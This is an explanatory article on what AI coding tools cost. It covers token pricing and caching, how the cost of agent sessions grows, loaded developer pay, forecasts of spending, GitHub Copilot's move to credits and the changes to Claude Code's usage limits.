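# The economics of AI coding tools: token prices, usage limits and developer productivity

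## What does a firm pay for when it buys an AI coding tool?

AI coding tools use a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, to write, change, explain and test software. Developers run them in their code editor, from a command line or in a browser. GitHub Copilot, Cursor, Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex are among the best known. When Copilot went on sale in 2022, it cost a small monthly fee per developer, and few managers had much reason to ask whether it was worth the money. The tools now take on far longer pieces of work, and vendors charge for much of that work by volume, so two developers on the same team can run up very different bills.

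### Tokens, context and the API rate

Vendors measure the use of a model in tokens. A token is roughly a short word or part of a longer one. An ordinary 10-kilobyte web page contains about 2,500 tokens, according to Anthropic's *Pricing*, the price list for its Claude models. Each model has an API rate, the published price per million tokens. An API, or application programming interface, lets other software send requests to the model. The rate is higher for output, the text the model returns, than for input, the text it receives.

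In November 2026 Anthropic charged $4 per million input tokens and $20 per million output tokens for Claude Opus 5.5, a model it sells for coding. Its price list gives the example of a one-hour coding session on that model that uses 50,000 input tokens, about twenty web pages of text, and 15,000 output tokens. The input costs 20 cents and the output 30 cents. Anthropic also charges 8 cents for the hour because the session runs on its servers, which brings the total to 58 cents.

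The input side of the bill grows in a way that surprises newcomers. A model keeps no memory between one request and the next, so the tool has to send everything relevant each time: its instructions, the files it has opened, the conversation so far. All of that text together is the context, and the vendor charges for it on every request. To soften this, vendors keep a processed copy of recent text for a few minutes or an hour and charge less when the tool sends the same text again. These are cached tokens. On Opus 5.5 they cost $0.20 per million, a twentieth of the normal input price. If 40,000 of the 50,000 input tokens in the example come from the cache, the session costs 43 cents instead of 58. (Anthropic also charges a premium for putting text into the cache in the first place, 1.25 times the input price for five minutes' storage, and its example leaves that out.)

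Fifty thousand tokens is light use for an hour, and an agent working through many steps can send that much context repeatedly. The choice of model affects the bill at least as much. On the same price list, the cheapest current model, Claude Haiku 5.5, costs $0.10 per million input tokens for shorter requests, while the most capable model on general sale, Claude Fable 5.2, costs $8.

### From completion to agents

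The first widely sold AI coding tool was Copilot, from GitHub, the code-hosting company that Microsoft owns. GitHub (2022) opened it to individual developers in June 2022 for $10 a month or $100 a year. Copilot suggested the next line of code as the developer typed, and could suggest whole functions when asked, according to SiliconANGLE's *GitHub’s AI-powered developer assistant Copilot is now available to all programmers* (2022). With this kind of tool, called code completion, the developer reads each suggestion, accepts or ignores it, and keeps typing. In December, GitHub (2022) added a business version at $19 per user per month. A subscription like this, for one named user at a fixed price, is called a seat.

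A coding agent takes an instruction and carries out the steps itself. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes the agent built into Cursor in early 2025, which could search and edit files, run commands on the developer's machine, ask for more detail, and try again when something broke, without constant input. By late 2026, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, that model had run loosely specified engineering work for days and coordinated hundreds of subordinate agents in the company's own tests. This is a vendor's account of its own product, but the trend toward greater autonomy is clear.

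Flat fees became hard to sustain when tools moved from code completion to agents. Completion uses a limited number of tokens, since a developer types only so much in a day and each suggestion is short. An agent can use far more, because it can read a large code base, run the tests, read the error messages and start again, and a developer can run several at once. Under a flat fee, a customer paid the same for a quick question as for a session of several hours, though the two cost the vendor very different amounts. GitHub (2026) gave this reason for moving Copilot to token billing on 1 June 2026, with completions still unmetered. Other vendors also changed their pricing. LeadDev's *Your AI-coding budget just got a lot more complicated* (2026) reported that by April OpenAI had moved its business customers' coding use to token prices, and Cursor and Windsurf had replaced simple request counts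 with monthly credits or quotas. Sebastian Baltes, a professor of software engineering at Heidelberg, told the magazine that people had assumed efficiency would improve and token use would matter less over time. Instead, token use has come to matter more.

Jellyfish, which sells software for measuring engineering teams, dates the change in AI spending to the first half of 2026. In its customer data, AI spending was negligible for most of 2025. By March 2026, a few users were spending more on tokens in a month than a junior developer earns. These are extreme cases, and Jellyfish has an incentive to highlight them because it sells cost tracking, but they show that spending no longer has an obvious upper limit.

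Vendors have introduced usage limits, which determine how much work a subscription includes before the customer must wait or pay more, and employers have introduced spending caps for workers or teams.

### What else the money could buy

A manager who wants more software could also spend the same budget on people. The firm can hire developers, who learn its code and stay to maintain it, but it has to pay their salaries even when there isn't enough work for them. It can also buy outside labour, such as a freelancer for a single job, a contractor who works beside the staff for some months, or an outsourcing firm that takes over a whole project. The firm pays for outside labour by the hour or at a fixed price, and stops paying when the contract ends. The rate looks high compared with a salary because the worker has to cover insurance, taxes and idle weeks out of it.

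AI coding tools are the newest way for a firm to buy programming work, and they can start within minutes. As with a freelancer, someone on the staff still has to say what is wanted and check the result, and that person's time is part of the cost.

To compare any of these, a firm needs to know the loaded cost of its own workers, meaning the total cost of employing them, including pay, benefits, payroll taxes and overheads such as equipment, office space and management.

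### What a senior developer costs

The median US software developer earned $135,980 a year in May 2025, and the top tenth earned more than $214,670, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Software Developers, Quality Assurance Analysts, and Testers*. The Bureau has no separate category for senior staff, but the 75th percentile is a reasonable stand-in. It was $171,980 a year, or $82.68 an hour, according to WageDex's *Software Developer Job Outlook* (2026), which republishes the Bureau's full table.

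Employers pay benefits and taxes on top of wages. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Employer Costs for Employee Compensation* (2026) breaks down what private employers spent on professional staff of all kinds in March 2026. The last column below scales that breakdown up to a developer paid $82.68 an hour.

| Cost per hour worked | Average private-sector professional | Senior developer (scaled) |
|---|---|---|
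| Wages and salary | $50.53 | $82.68 |
| Paid leave | $6.76 | $11.06 |
| Bonuses, overtime and shift pay | $2.87 | $4.70 |
| Health and other insurance | $5.31 | $8.69 |
| Retirement plans | $2.73 | $4.47 |
| Social Security, Medicare and other legal requirements | $4.78 | $7.82 |
| Total | $72.99 | $119.43 |

(The components miss the totals by a cent or two because of rounding.)

That comes to about $119 per hour worked. A full-time year has about 1,835 hours of work after holidays and other paid leave, so this is roughly $219,000 a year before overheads.

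The table scales benefits in proportion to wages, using the Bureau's finding that wages make up 69% of total cost for professionals. The share is similar for well-paid workers across private industry, at 67% for those near the 90th percentile. A health plan costs about the same whatever a worker earns, but bonuses, leave and pensions rise faster than pay. Other choices move the figure by a few dollars. With the heavier benefits that professionals get in the information industry, which includes software publishers, the same developer costs about $127 an hour. The wage data are from May 2025, so the true figure for late 2026 is probably a little higher. The Bureau also doesn't list company stock as a benefit, though it can be a large part of pay at big technology firms.

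Overheads are harder to estimate. CloudZero, which sells software for tracking cloud spending, uses a rule of thumb of $250,000 a year for a US engineer's pay, benefits and overheads. The company does not tie that number to seniority or show how it arrived at it, but it is higher than the $219,000, as a figure that includes overheads should be. Over the same 1,835 hours, it comes to about $136 an hour. A range of $120 to $135 an hour is good enough for most purposes in the United States. Pay elsewhere is often much lower, which changes every calculation based on this range.

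At that hourly cost, a $19 monthly Copilot seat in 2022 was equivalent to about ten minutes of a senior developer's time. Almost any benefit would cover that, so firms had little reason to agonise over the purchase.

### Who counts as senior

Researchers mean different things by an "experienced" developer. Becker and colleagues at METR, an AI evaluation group, recruited people who typically had more than ten years in the profession. These developers had also spent an average of five years on the project they worked on during the study and made an average of 1,500 code contributions to it. The projects averaged about 1.1 million lines of code. METR paid the developers $150 an hour, close to the loaded cost of a developer at the 90th percentile.

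Company job titles miss one part of that definition, knowledge of the code base. A developer with fifteen years' experience who joined last month has a senior title but is new to the code, and might gain a good deal from a tool that can find things in it. Someone who wrote half of the code already knows where the problems are. Studies at large companies tend to sort developers by tenure or job level instead. *AI and jobs* (2025), a review of the evidence, summarises experiments of this kind at Microsoft, Accenture and a large manufacturer. The less experienced of the 4,867 developers took up the tool more readily and gained more from it, though the tool was the older GitHub Copilot.

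Studies disagree about how AI coding tools affect senior developers. *Fragmented Markers, Mixed Results* (Wittig, Mailach and Siegmund, 2026) reviewed 45 papers and found that developer experience was the explanation researchers most often offered for differing results. Juniors tended to gain more. For seniors, some studies found smaller gains, some found none, one found that only experienced developers benefited, and one found that seniors' output fell.

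This matters especially because seniors' hours are the most expensive, so shortening their tasks by a given percentage is worth more. Seniors also end up checking much of what the tools produce. On most teams a developer submits each change as a pull request, a proposal that a colleague reviews before it enters the product, and the hardest reviews usually go to the people who know the code best. A developer at the 25th percentile of pay costs about $73 an hour, calculated as above. If a tool saves that developer an hour but the resulting code takes a senior an extra 37 minutes to check, the firm has gained nothing.

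There is evidence that AI coding tools shift work to reviewers. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) surveyed 2,590 randomly sampled developers, who attributed a heavier review burden to AI-assisted authoring. They reported more and larger pull requests, lower quality, and authors who took too little responsibility for what they submitted. Developers who used AI tools to help with reviewing were no more likely to find the volume manageable. Behaviour is better evidence than survey answers, and *AI-Assisted Programming Decreases the Productivity of Experienced Developers* (2025) tracked open-source projects after Copilot's launch. It found that core contributors wrote less code relative to everyone else and reviewed slightly more, though the increase in reviewing was only weakly significant. The paper puts the relative drop in code contributions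 at 42.9%, but that looks like an error in converting from logarithms, since the coefficient it reports implies about 30%. The study covered volunteers using completion tools, so the size of the effect could be quite different in a company using agents.

### What has to be gained

Firms can misread figures like these in two ways when they set budgets. First, a time saving differs from the gain in output. A tool that cuts a two-hour task to an hour and a half saves 25% of the time, which makes room for up to 33% more tasks in a fixed working week, though developers may not fill that room with useful work. Second, the people or tasks in a study may differ from those left out, which creates a bias called the selection effect. If the heaviest users of an agent also submit the most pull requests, the agent may be helping them, or the busiest developers may have adopted it first. A randomised trial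 avoids this bias by assigning the tool to developers or tasks at random. Becker and colleagues randomised by task.

A firm buying seats at $19 a month could ignore these questions. An agent can cost hundreds or thousands of dollars a month, so the firm has to ask how many hours it saves developers who cost $120 or more an hour, after subtracting the time they spend checking its work and everyone else's. The firm also has to ask whether developers use the hours saved to produce software it would otherwise have paid someone to write.

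## How does a coding session become a bill, and how large is it?

New input, cached input and output each have their own rate, and the vendor adds up the charges for every request an agent sends:

$$\text{bill} = \sum_{\text{requests}} \left( N \times r_{\text{new}} + C \times r_{\text{cached}} + O \times r_{\text{output}} \right)$$

Here N, C and O are the new, cached and output tokens in a request, and each r is a price per token. *Context Has a Price* (2026) uses the same formula but divides every price by the price of a new input token. This gives U + cC + pO, where U, C and O are the session totals of new, cached and output tokens, c is the relative price of a cached token and p is the relative price of an output token. On the flagship models of late 2026, p is 5 and c is between one-fortieth and one-twentieth. Despite these ratios, cached text usually makes up most of an agent's bill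 and output only a small part, because agents read so much more than they write.

### Why an agent reads so much

The tool sends the whole context with every request, so the model reads the agent's history again at each step. If the agent searches the code for the cause of a failing test, the tool adds the results to the conversation, and the model reads them again when the agent opens a file, edits it and reruns the test. In a conversation of 100,000 tokens, a step that adds 2,000 tokens makes the model read 102,000.

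Take a session of 100 requests that starts with 20,000 tokens of context and grows by 2,000 with each request. The last request carries 218,000 tokens. Each piece of text is new only once, so the session has 218,000 tokens of new input. But the model reads far more than that in total:

$$100 \times 20{,}000 + 2{,}000 \times (0 + 1 + \dots + 99) = 11.9 \text{ million tokens}$$

If a session starts at S tokens and grows by g tokens per request, the model reads nS + gn(n−1)/2 tokens over n requests. The second term rises roughly with the square of n. With a starting size of 20,000 tokens and growth of 2,000 per request, it overtakes the first after about 20 requests. The model reads 11.9 million tokens over 100 requests and 43.8 million over 200, which is 3.7 times as many for twice the requests.

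Real sessions can use more tokens than this. *Inference Economics of Enterprise Coding Agents* (2026) examines one company's use of Claude Code. The company sent Anthropic's Opus model an average of about 480,000 tokens per request. Over the whole period studied, the model read 15.31 billion tokens and wrote 20.2 million, or about 760 read for every one written. In *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (2026), Bai, Huang and colleagues ran eight models as agents on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems from GitHub. The agents used about 1,200 times as many tokens as a conversation about code with several exchanges, and 3,500 times as many as a single coding question.

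The square law stops holding when the conversation nears its size limit, because Claude Code then summarises older history, and the context shrinks before growing again. However, Anthropic warns users that the model has to read the whole conversation once more to summarise it.

### The same session at November 2026 prices

To price the session we also need its output, and a reasonable guess is 500 tokens per request, or 50,000 in all. The median model call in *TraceLab* (2026), a study of recorded coding-agent sessions, produced 214 output tokens, and the company with the 480,000-token requests averaged about 630.

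The rates below are per million tokens and come from price lists published in November 2026 by Anthropic, OpenAI (*Flagship models*) and Google Cloud (*Cost of building and deploying AI models in Agent Platform*). Anthropic's list was also the source for the hour-long session in the last section.

| Model | New input | Cached input | Output | Session without caching | Session with caching |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
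| GPT-6.2 Astra | $8 | $0.40 | $40 | $97.20 | $8.85 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | $8 | $0.20 | $40 | $97.20 | $6.52 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $4 | $0.20 | $20 | $48.60 | $4.43 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | $3 | $0.15 | $15 | $36.45 | $3.16 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | $2 | $0.10 | $10 | $24.30 | $2.21 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | $2 | $0.10 | $10 | $24.30 | $2.21 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | $0.10 to $0.50 | $0.01 to $0.05 | $0.50 to $2.50 | $5.05 | $0.66 |

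(The last column includes the 25% premium that Anthropic and OpenAI charge for putting new text in a short-lived cache. Google starts charging it on 12 January 2027, which will add 16 cents to the Gemini session.)

Caching cuts the bill by about 90%, and without it hardly anyone would run agent sessions this long. At the company in *Inference Economics of Enterprise Coding Agents*, the cache supplied 99.3% of the tokens Opus read, which cut the cost by 88.6%. *Don't Break the Cache* (2026) compared three ways of using the cache over 500 agent sessions with four models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and found statistically significant savings on all of them.

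The price that vendors advertise, the one for new input, is a poor guide to what a session costs. Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra have the same input and output rates, yet the session costs 36% more on Astra because OpenAI charges twice as much for cached text. Similarly, when OpenAI went from GPT-6 Astra to GPT-6.2 Astra it lowered the input rate by only 20%, from $10 to $8, but it lowered the cached rate from $1.00 to $0.40. The example session would have cost $16.91 on the older model, so its price nearly halved. (This assumes that both models take the same steps, which they may not.)

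Anthropic charges five times as much for any Haiku request longer than 100,000 tokens. The example session passes that threshold at request 42, and the 59 requests above it account for 61 of the 66 cents. Most of Anthropic's current models have no such surcharge, so a request of 900,000 tokens is charged the same rate per token as one of 9,000.

On Opus 5.5, re-reading cached text makes up 53% of the $4.43, new text 25% and output 23%. That is close to what *TraceLab* found in real sessions, where re-reading made up 59.5% of the cost, new text 29.2% and output 11.2%. Cached text in those sessions cost about a tenth of the input rate. At a twentieth, which Anthropic and OpenAI now charge on several models, the same sessions would cost about 30% less.

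The average session in *TraceLab* cost $9.70 and the average model call cost 11 cents, which works out to nearly 90 calls per session. The example is therefore not extreme. But most sessions cost much less, and a few long ones account for much of the bill. The median session cost only 61 cents, while the most expensive 1% cost at least $178 each and made up at least 18% of total spending.

### What makes a session dearer

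Current models write out their reasoning before they answer, and vendors charge for it at the output rate, whether or not anyone reads it. Anthropic notes that the default allowance on some models is tens of thousands of tokens per request. If the model in the example reasoned for another 2,000 tokens before each step, the Opus bill would rise by $4.00, to $8.43. Developers can lower the effort setting for simple tasks.

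**Expired caches.** The cache lasts five minutes by default for developers who pay by the token and an hour for subscribers. After a longer break, the next message makes the vendor process the whole conversation again. At the end of the example session, that costs $1.09 on Opus instead of 4 cents. Ten breaks spread evenly over the session would add about $5.70, more than the session cost. Anthropic also sells an hour-long cache at twice the input rate. It would add 65 cents to this session, so it saves money from the second break.

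Caches can also fail even when there is no delay between requests. The vendor can reuse stored text only up to the first point where the new request differs from the old one, so deleting old context can cost more than it saves. Suppose an agent with 200,000 tokens of context on Opus 5.5 deletes 50,000 tokens of stale search results from near the start. This saves one cent on each later request, but the vendor has to process the remaining 150,000 tokens afresh, at an extra cost of about 72 cents. The deletion saves money only if the session continues for more than 70 further requests. *Context Has a Price* treats adding and removing context as a single accounting question because either change can disturb the cache and alter what the agent does next.

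**Parallel agents.** A developer can start a team of agents that divide up a task. Each agent has its own context and re-reads it at every step. According to Anthropic, such teams use about seven times as many tokens as a standard session when the agents are in planning mode, where they explore the code and propose an approach before changing anything. At that multiple, the example session on Opus would cost about $31. Splitting up the work can save tokens, because the amount re-read grows with the square of a session's length, so several short contexts need less re-reading than one long one. But each agent has to load its own instructions and often reads the same files as the others.

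Anthropic charges double for a mode of Fable 5.2 that produces output up to 2.5 times faster. OpenAI sells a mode called Ultrafast at three times the standard rate, rising to six times on 1 March 2027. Both vendors halve their rates for work that can wait, but that is little help to a developer who is waiting for the output.

### One task, many possible bills

The cost varies even when the task, model and settings are fixed. Bai and colleagues ran each model four times on each of their 500 problems. On average, the most expensive of the four runs cost about twice as much as the cheapest, and in the most extreme cases one run used 30 times as many tokens as another. The agent might find the right file at once or open a dozen wrong ones first, and everything it opens stays in the conversation.

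The success rate rose modestly from the cheapest run to the next cheapest, then levelled off even as token use kept rising. In the more expensive runs, the agents opened and edited the same files repeatedly, which suggests they were lost rather than thorough. Agents were also bad at giving up, and the customer pays for failed attempts too. On the 100 problems that no model solved, they generally used more tokens than on the 230 that every model solved. The difference was under half a million tokens for OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.2 and about two million for Kimi-K2, a Chinese model.

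The difficulty of a task isn't a reliable guide to its cost either. Professional developers had estimated how long each problem would take a person, and their estimates were only weakly related to token use (a rank correlation of 0.32, where 1 would be a perfect match). About 7% of the problems expected to take under 15 minutes used more tokens than the average problem expected to take over an hour. When Bai and colleagues had the models inspect the code and estimate their own token use in advance, the correlation with actual use never exceeded 0.39, and every model guessed too low. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave the best estimates, but making them cost about a third as much as the task itself.

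Token use also depends on the programming language. Wu, Anderson and Guha (2026), in *The Best Programming Language for Tokenmaxxing*, gave agents problems of matched difficulty in different languages and found large differences that held across models. In unfamiliar languages, the agents repeatedly wrote code that would not compile and sometimes wrote a prototype in Python before translating it.

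This much noise can make a trial misleading. *Does Code Cleanliness Affect Coding Agents?* (2026) tested agents on 27 tasks, using a cleaner and a messier version of the same code and running each combination ten times. Agents used anywhere from 47% fewer input tokens to 44% more on the cleaner version, depending on the task, with a median of 4.5% fewer. Even after ten runs on each side, a difference of around 10% on a single task may be noise, according to the study. A firm that tries two tools once each on the same bug therefore learns almost nothing about which is cheaper.

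Most of this evidence comes from benchmarks, where agents work alone. A developer supervising an agent can stop a run that has gone wrong, so the worst cases may be rarer in everyday work. But the trend is toward longer runs with less supervision.

### What firms spend per developer

Anthropic's *Manage costs effectively*, a guide for Claude Code users, put the average cost in July 2025 at $6 per developer per day, with 90% of users below $12 a day. The monthly cost was about $50 to $60 with Claude Sonnet 4. The 2026 version gives about $13 per active day, with 90% of users below $30, and $150 to $250 a month. Anthropic makes Claude Code, so it has a reason to make the average look affordable. The figures also exclude what the same developers spend on other tools.

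Dividing the monthly figures by the daily ones gives a rough average of eight to ten active days per user a month in 2025 and twelve to nineteen in 2026. So developers are using the tool on more days and spending about twice as much per day.

A change of model may explain a good part of that doubling. Anthropic's *Claude Enterprise consumption guide* now recommends Opus as the default in Claude Code. The example session would have cost $5.07 on Sonnet 4 and $8.45 on Opus 4.8 or Opus 5. On the current version, Opus 5.5, it costs $4.43, less than on Sonnet 4, a smaller model from 2025. If the daily average keeps rising at the new prices, it will be because developers are sending more tokens.

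Computer Weekly's *Gartner* reported in mid-2026 that, of the technology leaders surveyed through Gartner Peer Insights, 23% said they spent $200 to $500 per developer per month on tokens for coding agents, and 6% said they spent more than $2,000. (iStart's *AI coding costs poised to overtake developer pay* gives 5% for the top group.) The other seven in ten must have spent less than $200 or between $500 and $2,000, or given no figure, so the survey does not show what a typical firm spends. Gartner analyst Nitish Tyagi said in ITPro's *Surging AI costs could exceed developer salaries by 2028* that many organisations were still in the $200 to $500 range. That is a little above Anthropic's average, as one would expect if some developers use several tools.

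The highest figure comes from Ramp, which sells corporate cards and expense-management software and can therefore see what its customers buy. Landymore (2026), in *CEOs Now Being Forced to Reverse Course, Cut AI Spending*, reported in June that the firms in Ramp's data that spend most heavily on AI paid about $7,500 per employee per month. That figure covers all AI spending, not just coding tools, and all employees, not just developers. It also describes only the top spenders among Ramp's own customers. Still, it shows that some firms already spend thousands of dollars per employee each month on AI.

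*The Token Efficiency Index* (2026) found a similar spread on a public leaderboard where developers volunteer their own usage. Organisations spent between $85 and $118,000 over the 120 days to mid-July 2026. None had more than 14 accounts, so the one that spent the most averaged at least $2,100 a month per account. People who join a leaderboard for token use are not typical.

Some individual bills are higher still. Landymore mentions an employee who spent over $150,000 in a month. Tyagi told Computer Weekly about a developer at an Indian IT company whose usage cost $20,000. Managers investigated, found that the developer was modernising an old system, and decided the cost was justified.

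A large bill doesn't always mean a lot of new code. *The AI Era's Lines of Code?* (2026) followed 404 engineers at a software company that meters every call to a coding agent, and found that up to about two-fifths of their spending did not vary with their weekly output. In 89% of their evaluations of an agent, technical staff had used it that week for something besides writing code. Some of that will have been useful work that doesn't change the repository, such as understanding unfamiliar code.

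### Will tokens cost more than developers by 2028?

Gartner (2026) predicted in June that AI coding costs would overtake the average developer's salary by 2028. It gave no salary figure or method, and it may benefit from an alarming forecast because it sells advice on controlling these costs. But the claim is easy to test against the figures above.

The median US developer earns $135,980 a year, or about $11,330 a month. The table shows how fast a firm's spending per developer would have to grow from mid-2026 to match that, depending on its starting level and on whether "by 2028" means the beginning or the end of that year.

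| Monthly spending in mid-2026 | Increase needed | Growth per year, to reach it by the start of 2028 | Growth per year, to reach it by the end of 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $200 (the middle of Anthropic's range) | 57-fold | 15-fold | 5-fold |
| $500 (the top of Gartner's common band) | 23-fold | 8-fold | 3.5-fold |
| $2,000 (Gartner's heaviest spenders) | 6-fold | 3-fold | 2-fold |
| $7,500 (Ramp's heaviest spenders) | 1.5-fold | 32% | 18% |

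Anthropic's monthly average rose between 2.5-fold and 5-fold from mid-2025 to 2026, partly because developers used the tool on more days. That source of growth is limited because a month has only about 21 working days, so the rise is weaker support for growth of 3.5-fold a year than it may appear. Spending per active day, which has more room to grow, a little more than doubled. If it continued at that pace until the end of 2028, and every developer used the tool every working day, the average would be about $1,900 a month. If the doubling had taken nine months instead of a year, the average would be about $3,600. Either way, the average US developer would still cost several times as much as the tokens.

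These estimates could fail if agents run unattended overnight or dozens at a time. Working days would then no longer limit use, and the multipliers for parallel agents would matter more than Anthropic's past averages. Tyagi also expects light users to become mainstream users as they get used to the tools. But someone has to approve the spending, and Uber, for example, has already imposed a monthly cap per employee.

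Gartner also assumed in its forecast that vendors would raise model prices to pay for infrastructure and become profitable. Landymore argued in June that vendors were subsidising tokens and that prices might never be lower. But list prices have fallen since then. Anthropic cut the price of its top general model from $10 to $8 per million input tokens between Fable 5.1 and Fable 5.2, and OpenAI made the same cut on Astra. Some discounts are ending, though. Google's half-price promotion on Gemini 4 Carbon ran out at the end of November, and its introductory price for Gemini 3.8 Flash doubles in January. If list prices keep falling, token use will have to grow even faster than the table suggests for Gartner's forecast to be right.

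The forecast is much more plausible in countries where developers earn less. Tyagi pointed out that $2,000 a month is more than the average software developer earns in India. Vendors' list prices don't fall with local wages, so a firm there pays much the same for a session as a firm in California. Spending would have to grow by a factor of 1.7 to 2.5 each year to get from $200 or $500 a month to $2,000 by the end of 2028, and Anthropic's daily average has been growing at about that rate.

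## How do vendors set prices and usage limits?

Many developers use a subscription and never pay the list price for tokens. The vendor decides how much use the monthly fee covers and what happens when the allowance runs out. It can therefore raise or lower the effective price without changing the advertised fee, as several vendors did in 2026.

### Three ways to charge

Under a flat seat with limits, the customer pays a fixed fee and the vendor caps usage in a given period. The customer knows what it will spend but not how much work it will get, because vendors rarely state the limit in tokens. Individual Claude subscriptions work this way.

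A seat with included credits gives the developer an allowance in money instead. The tool deducts each request at the API rate, and the firm pays by the token once the allowance has gone. If F is the fee, A the allowance and V the value of a month's use at API rates, then

$$\text{bill} = F + \max(0,\; V - A)$$

GitHub uses this scheme for its business plans and sets A equal to F, which reduces the formula to the larger of F and V. The fee is therefore a minimum spend. A firm pays $19 for a developer who uses $5 of tokens on a $19 seat, and $60 for one who uses $60 of tokens.

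Under pure metering there is no fee, and the bill is V. Software firms that call a model through the API have always paid this way. Some hybrid plans charge a seat fee and meter all use on top.

### GitHub Copilot's credits

Until June 2026, each paid Copilot plan included a monthly allowance of "premium requests", which more powerful models used up faster. On 1 June GitHub replaced them with AI credits worth one cent each. It now converts the input, output and cached tokens in every request into credits at the model's API rate. Individuals on annual plans keep premium requests until their plan expires, but GitHub raised the number that each model uses up.

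The monthly fees stayed the same. The table shows what each one buys.

| Plan | Monthly fee | Included use | Included use per dollar of fee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pro | $10 | $15 | $1.50 |
| Pro+ | $39 | $70 | $1.79 |
| Max | $100 | $200 | $2.00 |
| Business | $19 | $19 | $1.00 |
| Enterprise | $39 | $39 | $1.00 |

GitHub at first offered individuals only as many credits as they paid for. After customers asked whether that would last the month, GitHub added a "flex allotment" to Pro and Pro+ and introduced the Max plan. GitHub promises never to change the part that matches the fee, but it can change the flex part as model prices and efficiency change. An individual on Max therefore gets $200 of use but can count on only $100 in the long run.

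Existing business customers got a bonus in June, July and August, when a Business seat included $30 of credits and an Enterprise seat $70. When the bonus ended, included use fell by 37% on Business and 44% on Enterprise, with no change in the fee.

The example session of 100 requests from the last section costs $4.43 on Claude Opus 5.5, so a Business seat's allowance covers about four such sessions a month, assuming that Copilot charges Anthropic's list rates. The same session costs $2.21 on Claude Sonnet 5.5 or GPT-6.2 Sol, so the allowance covers eight. A developer who uses an agent every day will use up the allowance in the first week or two.

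Code completions remain unlimited on every paid plan, as do next edit suggestions, which predict where the developer will edit next. Chat, the command-line tool, the agent that runs on GitHub's servers and agents from other companies use credits, according to GitHub's *Preparing for your move to usage-based billing*. Reviews by Copilot also use paid minutes on GitHub Actions, its service for running automated jobs. Under the old scheme, developers who ran out of premium requests could continue with a cheaper model. GitHub removed that fallback, so developers who run out of credits must now pay to keep using the features that require them.

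Firms can pool their credits. For example, ten Business seats together include $190 of credits. If eight developers use $5 each and two use $75 each, the pool covers all $190 of usage. With separate allowances, the two heavy users would each exceed theirs by $56, and the firm would pay $302 in total. Pooling matters most in firms where a few people do most of the agent work, which the spending figures above suggest is common.

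Administrators can limit spending with budgets. GitHub's *Budgets for usage-based billing* describes a per-user budget that counts everything a person uses and always stops them at the limit. Budgets for a team, an organisation or the whole enterprise cap only the extra charges after the pool of included credits runs out. A firm with 400 Business seats and a $5,000 enterprise budget can therefore pay up to $12,600, including $7,600 in seat fees. That limit holds only if the administrator has turned on a setting that stops usage when the budget runs out. The setting is off by default, and without it the charges continue. University of Minnesota's *What's New on the UMN Enterprise* (2026) reports that, after analysing June's usage, the university set its per-user budget at 40,000 credits a month, which is $400, or 21 times what a Business seat includes.

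GitHub has kept changing the terms since August. In April it stopped selling Business seats through its website over concerns about reliability. On 1 September it began reopening sign-ups to customers who pay by card or PayPal, and it now charges them for each seat before the user gets access (GitHub, 2026). Existing customers who pay that way have also paid up front since October. A firm that removes a seat mid-month gets no refund for the rest of the month. On 28 September GitHub raised the default effort level for Copilot's code reviews from "Lite" to "Balanced", which may raise bills for firms that never changed the setting. It then let organisations pay for members' reviews centrally, so a review no longer has to count against the quota of the developer who requested it (GitHub, *Copilot code review*, 2026).

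The biggest change came on 28 October. *GitHub Universe* (Constantin, 2026) reported that customers of GitHub Enterprise, the company's code-hosting product for large firms, can now use every Copilot feature without a Copilot subscription and pay only for the credits they use. For now, they have to arrange this through GitHub's sales team. Firms with Copilot seats can keep them. Each seat fee buys credits of equal value, so it works as a minimum spend, and dropping seats saves money only if a firm's total use is below its total fees. A firm with 400 Business seats and average use of $12 per developer would pay $4,800 a month instead of $7,600. If average use were $50, it would pay $20,000 either way.

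### Claude Code's five-hour and weekly windows

Anthropic includes Claude Code in its Pro, Max and Team subscriptions, with both a five-hour and a weekly usage limit. A developer who hits the five-hour limit in the morning can resume in the afternoon, but one who hits the weekly limit may have to wait days or buy credits to continue.

Anthropic introduced the weekly limit in August 2025, after some subscribers had left Claude Code running around the clock. One subscriber on a $200 plan had used tens of thousands of dollars' worth of tokens in a month. The company changed the limit twice in 2026. It doesn't publish the limit in tokens, so the table uses an index in which the old limit is 100.

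| Period in 2026 | Weekly limit | Fee per unit of weekly capacity |
|---|---|---|
| Before 13 May | 100 | 100 |
| 13 May to 13 September | 150 | 67 |
| From 14 September | 125 | 80 |

On 29 August, Anthropic announced the last of these changes as a permanent 25% increase, and said in the same thread that it was a 17% reduction compared with that day. Both figures are correct: if the old standard limit is 100, the temporary limit was 150 and the new one is 125. Le Monde Informatique's *Claude Code* pointed out that a team that had planned its work around the temporary limit now had to use less, accept more interruptions or buy more capacity. A team that had fully used ten seats in August needed twelve to do the same work in late September.

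The temporary limit had lasted long enough for people to get used to it. Anthropic first set it to end on 13 July, then moved the date to 19 July, 19 August, 31 August and finally 13 September. *Claude Code May–August 2026 weekly limits promotion* (Anthropic, 2026) gives the 19 August date. In *The Raise That Is a Cut*, a blog post by a developer, paddo (2026) argued that customers come to see a four-month promotion as the normal product, so ending it can only feel like a cut. paddo also argued that the limit is the real price of a flat subscription, because the fee is public and hard to change, so the vendor instead adjusts how much the customer gets for it.

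I think the table supports that, but only for some customers. Neither the promotion nor its end affected developers who never reached the old limit of 100. Only people who used their whole allowance saw the price per unit of capacity fall by a third in May and rise by a fifth in September. It is also hard for anyone outside Anthropic to tell how much usage 125 represents, because the company last gave its standard limits as hours per week in 2025, for models it has since replaced.

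In October Anthropic renamed its two larger individual plans. Max 5x, at $100 a month, became Max, and Max 20x, at $200, became Ultra. According to EconoTimes' *Claude Drops Five-Hour Cap for Verified Ultra Subscribers*, the prices and weekly limits stayed the same, but Anthropic removed the five-hour limit for verified Ultra accounts. Some newer accounts keep it until Anthropic has checked them for fraud. Verified Ultra subscribers can now use their whole weekly allowance in two long days, which suits someone who runs several agents at once against a deadline.

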